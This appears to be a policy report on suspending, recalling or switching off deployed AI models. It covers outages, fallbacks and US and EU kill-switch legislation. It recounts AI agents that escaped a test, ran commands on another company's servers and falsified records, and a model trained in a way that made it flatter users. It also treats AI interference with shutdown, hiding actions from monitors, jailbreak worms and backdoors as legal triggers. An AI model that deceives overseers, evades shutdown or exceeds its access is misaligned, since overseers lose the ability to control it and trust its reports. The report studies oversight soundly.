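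None of these incidents has a published estimate of the losses, and the available complaint counts are a poor substitute. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes a failure on 3 September 2026 that drew more complaints about ChatGPT than any other in over a year on Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Complaints reflect annoyance at least as much as damage, and users can blame the wrong product. Early on 1 December, a fault affected only the pages where OpenAI's customers check their API usage, yet more than 80% of the problem reports at the time were about ChatGPT.

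A withdrawal can be more harmful than an outage because it stops every request to the model and may last weeks. During an outage, some requests usually still succeed, and most people expect the service back the same day. But a withdrawal can also be less harmful, because the provider can warn customers and offer a replacement, as Anthropic could in June 2026, when most Fable users were able to switch to Opus 4.8. A four-hour outage is therefore a poor guide to the effects of losing a model for two weeks, by which time customers may have found alternatives or run out of ways to cope.

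### Dependence in critical services

Withdrawal is likely to do the most harm where people can no longer do the work themselves. Chemical plants show how this can happen even with good safety equipment. Their emergency systems work independently of any AI, shutting valves when pressure, temperature or gas levels become dangerous. Plants mostly use AI on top of these systems to suggest settings, predict failures and sort alarms. Some have given it more control, as when the companies Yokogawa and JSR let AI control part of a plant for 35 days in a field test.

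If such a plant lost its AI, the emergency equipment would still prevent many accidents, but operators who had rarely chosen the settings themselves would find it harder to keep the plant running. Research on aviation and medicine has linked long reliance on automation to declining skills, and in some cases people who lost the tool performed worse than people who had never had it. There appear to be no sector-wide studies of this effect for AI in chemical plants. A plant could test for it by switching off the AI in an exercise and measuring how long operators took to bring the process under stable manual control. If they took hours when their manager had assumed minutes, the plant would not be ready for a withdrawal.

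Hospitals that use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal test results face a similar risk. If the AI were withdrawn, staff might still have every instrument they need, but they would have to find the urgent cases among many more alarms.

*Can't we just unplug it?* points out that people also have a reason to resist switching something off whenever they would lose their livelihood or comfort. It predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems will matter perhaps as much as economic dependence. Attachment could delay a withdrawal even when no essential service is at stake, because a provider that expects angry customers may wait for stronger evidence than the danger justifies.

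### How well organisations have prepared

Many organisations would struggle to stop their own agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its survey asked about stopping an agent, not about continuing to work without one. Even so, an organisation that has never stopped an agent is unlikely to know what would happen if a provider stopped it without warning.

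Specialists who spoke to ITPro recommended that organisations list where they use AI models and what depends on each one, then prepare a fallback for their most important work. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to be hit harder because they can afford fewer alternatives. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advised organisations to avoid relying on a single provider.

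Having a second provider is sensible, but the failures of 3 September show that it may not be enough. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems that morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected companies using its computers. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, also had trouble, which it attributed to the failures of Claude and Grok.

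A backup can also fail because it shares something other than the model with the main system, such as a login page or a network provider. OpenAI (2026) reported that a disruption to ChatGPT on 20 April 2026 also stopped some users from logging in to Codex and OpenAI's developer platform. Those users could not have reached a fallback model behind the same login page. On 18 November 2025, an outside networking company's faulty settings blocked many visitors from OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but OpenAI (2025) said that its API and ChatGPT's mobile apps kept working. Customers who could reach the same model through the API or apps had a working backup, but switching to another service that used the same networking company might not have helped.

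Capacity is a further problem, because every customer of a withdrawn model needs a replacement at once. Suppose three providers each handle 100 requests a second and could handle 120. If one withdraws its service, the other two have room for only 40 of the 100 displaced requests. Switching to a second provider can therefore work for one well-prepared company but not for all of them. The withdrawing provider's own fallback model avoids this shortage because it can run on the chips the withdrawn model was using, but it is also the model most likely to share the original weakness. Customers who cannot tolerate an interruption need both a second provider and the fallback, and perhaps a way to work without AI.

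### What each response would achieve

The value of a fallback or a full suspension depends on the threat, and both leave some harm untouched.

| Threat | What a fallback model would achieve | What full suspension would achieve | What neither would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned instances acting together | Remove the suspect version, though an older model with similar training may behave the same way | Stop every instance on the provider's servers | Copies running elsewhere, and the use of passwords or code that instances left behind |
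| Jailbreak or backdoor that spreads | Help if the attack fails on the older model and that model does not have the same backdoor | Stop the hosted model from spreading the jailbreak or responding to the trigger | Infected text in customers' files, attacks on other models, and downloaded copies that contain the backdoor |
| Bug with no attacker | Usually restore good answers if the bug is in the new weights, but not if both models use the same faulty software | Stop the bad answers, usually at a higher cost than a repair or rollback | Harm from answers that customers have already acted on |
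| AI-assisted attack by untraceable users | Slow the attackers only as far as the older model is worse at their task | Deny them this model, which helps while substitutes are much weaker | Attacks using other models, and access to victims' systems that attackers already have |

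## Which incidents count as triggers in law and company policy

The US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because no federal law defined which AI incidents were serious enough to justify switching a model off. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls governments' legal grounds for such orders "muddled and fragmented". Britain's export law could cover AI too, but its main purpose is to stop technology from leaving the country. Members of Congress have since proposed several definitions of such an incident, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

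### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed definition is in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others through an API or hosted service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that only publishes weights would be exempt.

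Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt new models, because they earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government acted. The sponsors probably meant revenue from such systems in general. The Department of Homeland Security could clarify this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

An incident would count if, outside of testing, an AI system did any of the following:

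- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- hid an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Every kind of incident except unintended behaviour counts even if it causes no harm, so the government could act on early signs of danger. But the definition of lost control is very broad. An agent that deletes a file against instructions is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and a company would have to report every such case within 15 days of learning about it.

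After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, and tell users how the order affected them. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to reply, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline in hours for either the decision or the shutdown.

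Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than even the smaller fine. A company that earned $40 billion a year would take in about $110 million a day and might be able to afford to defy an order, though the government could also sue.

The bill calls milder measures "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien, Ee and Williams used in 2023. These measures include slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, which is close to Scher's safe fallback. However, the secretary would only have to consider requiring them when writing the rules. If the final rules left them out, a company could comply by having a working switch, even if it had no replacement for the system.

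### Why the July attack may fall outside the bill

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles to applying the bill to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model that carried out most of the attack.

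Neither obstacle would necessarily block an order. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment by the time they ran commands on another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which could include everything agents do until a test ends. An order might also have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, but not to the prototype behind most of the attack.

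Some exclusion for testing is necessary, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn about it and should not have to report an emergency each time they succeed. A better exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

The gap may exist because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The date also weakens the claim in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, although the break-in probably influenced how people received the bill.

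### The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred. The risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributes. The model must also either provide help that is not otherwise publicly available with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

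The power would cover development and internal use, so officials could have applied it to OpenAI's prototype if they had found a risk on that scale. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's argument that other public models could find the same flaws could have served as a legal defence. The Commerce Department would have had to justify its order at an expedited hearing.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without advance notice if the danger left no time. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed independent assessors, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. That is far too slow for a jailbreak worm, though nothing in the summary would stop an assessor from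 acting sooner. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

No other federal power could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If Congress passed both bills, it would therefore have to decide how this bill fits with Homeland Security's power under H.R. 9917.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk in much the same way but only requires developers to report incidents. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Trahan's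 summary omits that condition for stolen weights, which is sensible because withdrawing the model would not affect stolen copies.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes only deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking, so the agents' falsified records might have counted under SB 53, though H.R. 9917 would probably exclude them.

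### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while recall takes it away from those who already have it, so a recall is closer to switching off a model in use. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

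Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate" and does not list the incidents that would justify one. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This flexibility lets the Commission respond to unforeseen threats, but providers cannot tell in advance what would lead to a recall. The procedure also has no fast track for an incident that develops overnight.

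The Act defines serious incidents more precisely for reporting purposes. They include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable models must report them without undue delay.

### What companies have promised

Companies' safety frameworks mostly concern delaying a model's release rather than withdrawing one already in use. For example, a promise Anthropic made in 2023 covered only new models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes the company as promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and accuses it of not acting on that promise.

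Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic would replace a model already in use with a less capable one if the model had crossed a danger threshold and temporary measures could not make it safe. The replacement would remain until adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

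OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field. For "Critical" ability, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) requires a review of the safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable.

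These thresholds measure what a model can do. An incident may reveal that a model has crossed one, but neither framework appears to list any incident that automatically leads to withdrawal. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity after a serious alert, adopted after the July attack, comes closer to an automatic trigger. Its time limit is much shorter than any deadline in these laws and bills, but the company's staff still decide whether an alert is false.

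### The four threats under each definition

| Threat | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 (reports only) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned instances acting together | Yes in public use, even without harm; doubtful in a test | If they threaten catastrophic harm, even inside the company | If someone is hurt, or if they deceive the developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Recall possible once the model is on the market |
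| Jailbreak or backdoor that spreads | Probably, if it makes the system change its safety rules or pursue an unintended goal | If it threatens catastrophic harm | Usually only after serious harm | Recall possible |
| Bug with no attacker | Usually only after ten deaths or $100 million of damage | Almost never | Almost never | Report after one death or serious harm; recall possible |
| AI-assisted attack by untraceable users | Probably only after ten deaths or $100 million of damage | If the model's help is not available elsewhere and threatens catastrophic harm | After catastrophic harm | Recall possible |

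Most ordinary bugs don't meet the American definitions. The bug that made GPT-4 produce nonsense in February 2024 would have met none of them. A fault in a dosing assistant that killed 60 patients would count under H.R. 9917 but probably not under the FRONTIER Act, because a wrong dose is not a weapon, a deliberate crime or an escape from control. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is harder to classify. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so someone could argue that it was pursuing an unintended goal.

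The June jailbreak would probably not have counted under H.R. 9917, because testing revealed it and there is no public evidence that it caused harm. A jailbreak worm would be more likely to count, because the bill's examples of lost control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission.

Whether an AI-assisted attack counts as a trigger under H.R. 9917 depends largely on who the "operator" is, a term the bill does not define. If an attacker who directs a model through an API is its operator, the model is pursuing the goal its operator intended. The attack could then count only on the basis of damage the developer had not intended. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign might not have met that test, since only a handful of its break-ins are known to have succeeded and nobody has published an estimate of the damage.

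### Who should hold the switch

Providers have an incentive to switch off their systems too late, and the case for a government power to order a shutdown starts there. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Some in the industry are open to a rule, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September, according to USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

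Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown switch but let the company decide when to use it. This avoids giving officials a power they might abuse. But OpenAI already has ways to take down its public models, so the bill would change little for a company like it. Providers would also still have the same reasons to delay.

Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, A News reports. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad mandate that could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. He calls his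 bill imperfect but necessary in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable, and the size tests in H.R. 9917 partly address it by exempting most small companies. Shutting down a large model would still disable any prescription software built on it, which is a good reason to require a tested fallback but a weak reason not to have a switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are already common in refineries and chemical plants. The comparison has limits, because a plant can measure dangerous pressure with a gauge, but nobody can measure a model's goals as reliably.

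In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. Each federal bill names a decision-maker, but the bills name three different ones: Homeland Security, Commerce and the company itself.

The other two complaints are harder to answer. Law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that the software directing an agent can switch from one company's model to another's, so an order to one provider may not stop the agent. H.R. 9917 would let officials act only against the company whose system had the incident. The second complaint is that the bill defines lost control so broadly that companies have little idea which minor failures might lead to an order, although any response would have to be proportionate.

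A government shutdown switch could cause harm. A specialist quoted by Computer Weekly warned that attackers might steal the switch, fake an order or demand a ransom, and that nobody had decided what should happen after a false alarm shuts down something critical. Providers already control their own switches, so the new danger is mainly that someone could forge a government order, and H.R. 9917 contains no procedure for verifying that an order is real. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that officials would be more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency, and that companies might do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

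The FRONTIER Act does more to limit misuse, because its orders expire and the government must justify them. H.R. 9917 requires a report to Congress but sets no expiry date, so a company could remain under an order long after the danger had passed. But H.R. 9917's triggers can cover a model that hides its actions before anyone can show that 50 lives are at risk. A law would answer many of the objections if it combined these early triggers with orders that expired within days unless officials justified them.

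### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Paul's objection blocked only the fast route for Kennedy's bill. Any bill that does not pass before 3 January will have to start again in the new Congress.

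*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may continue without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. The original bill would bar states from adding to its rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while her version would override only weaker state laws. By late November, she had published a summary of her version but not the bill text.

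Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) notes that President Trump can veto any bill and has said regulation could slow the United States in its race with China. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.
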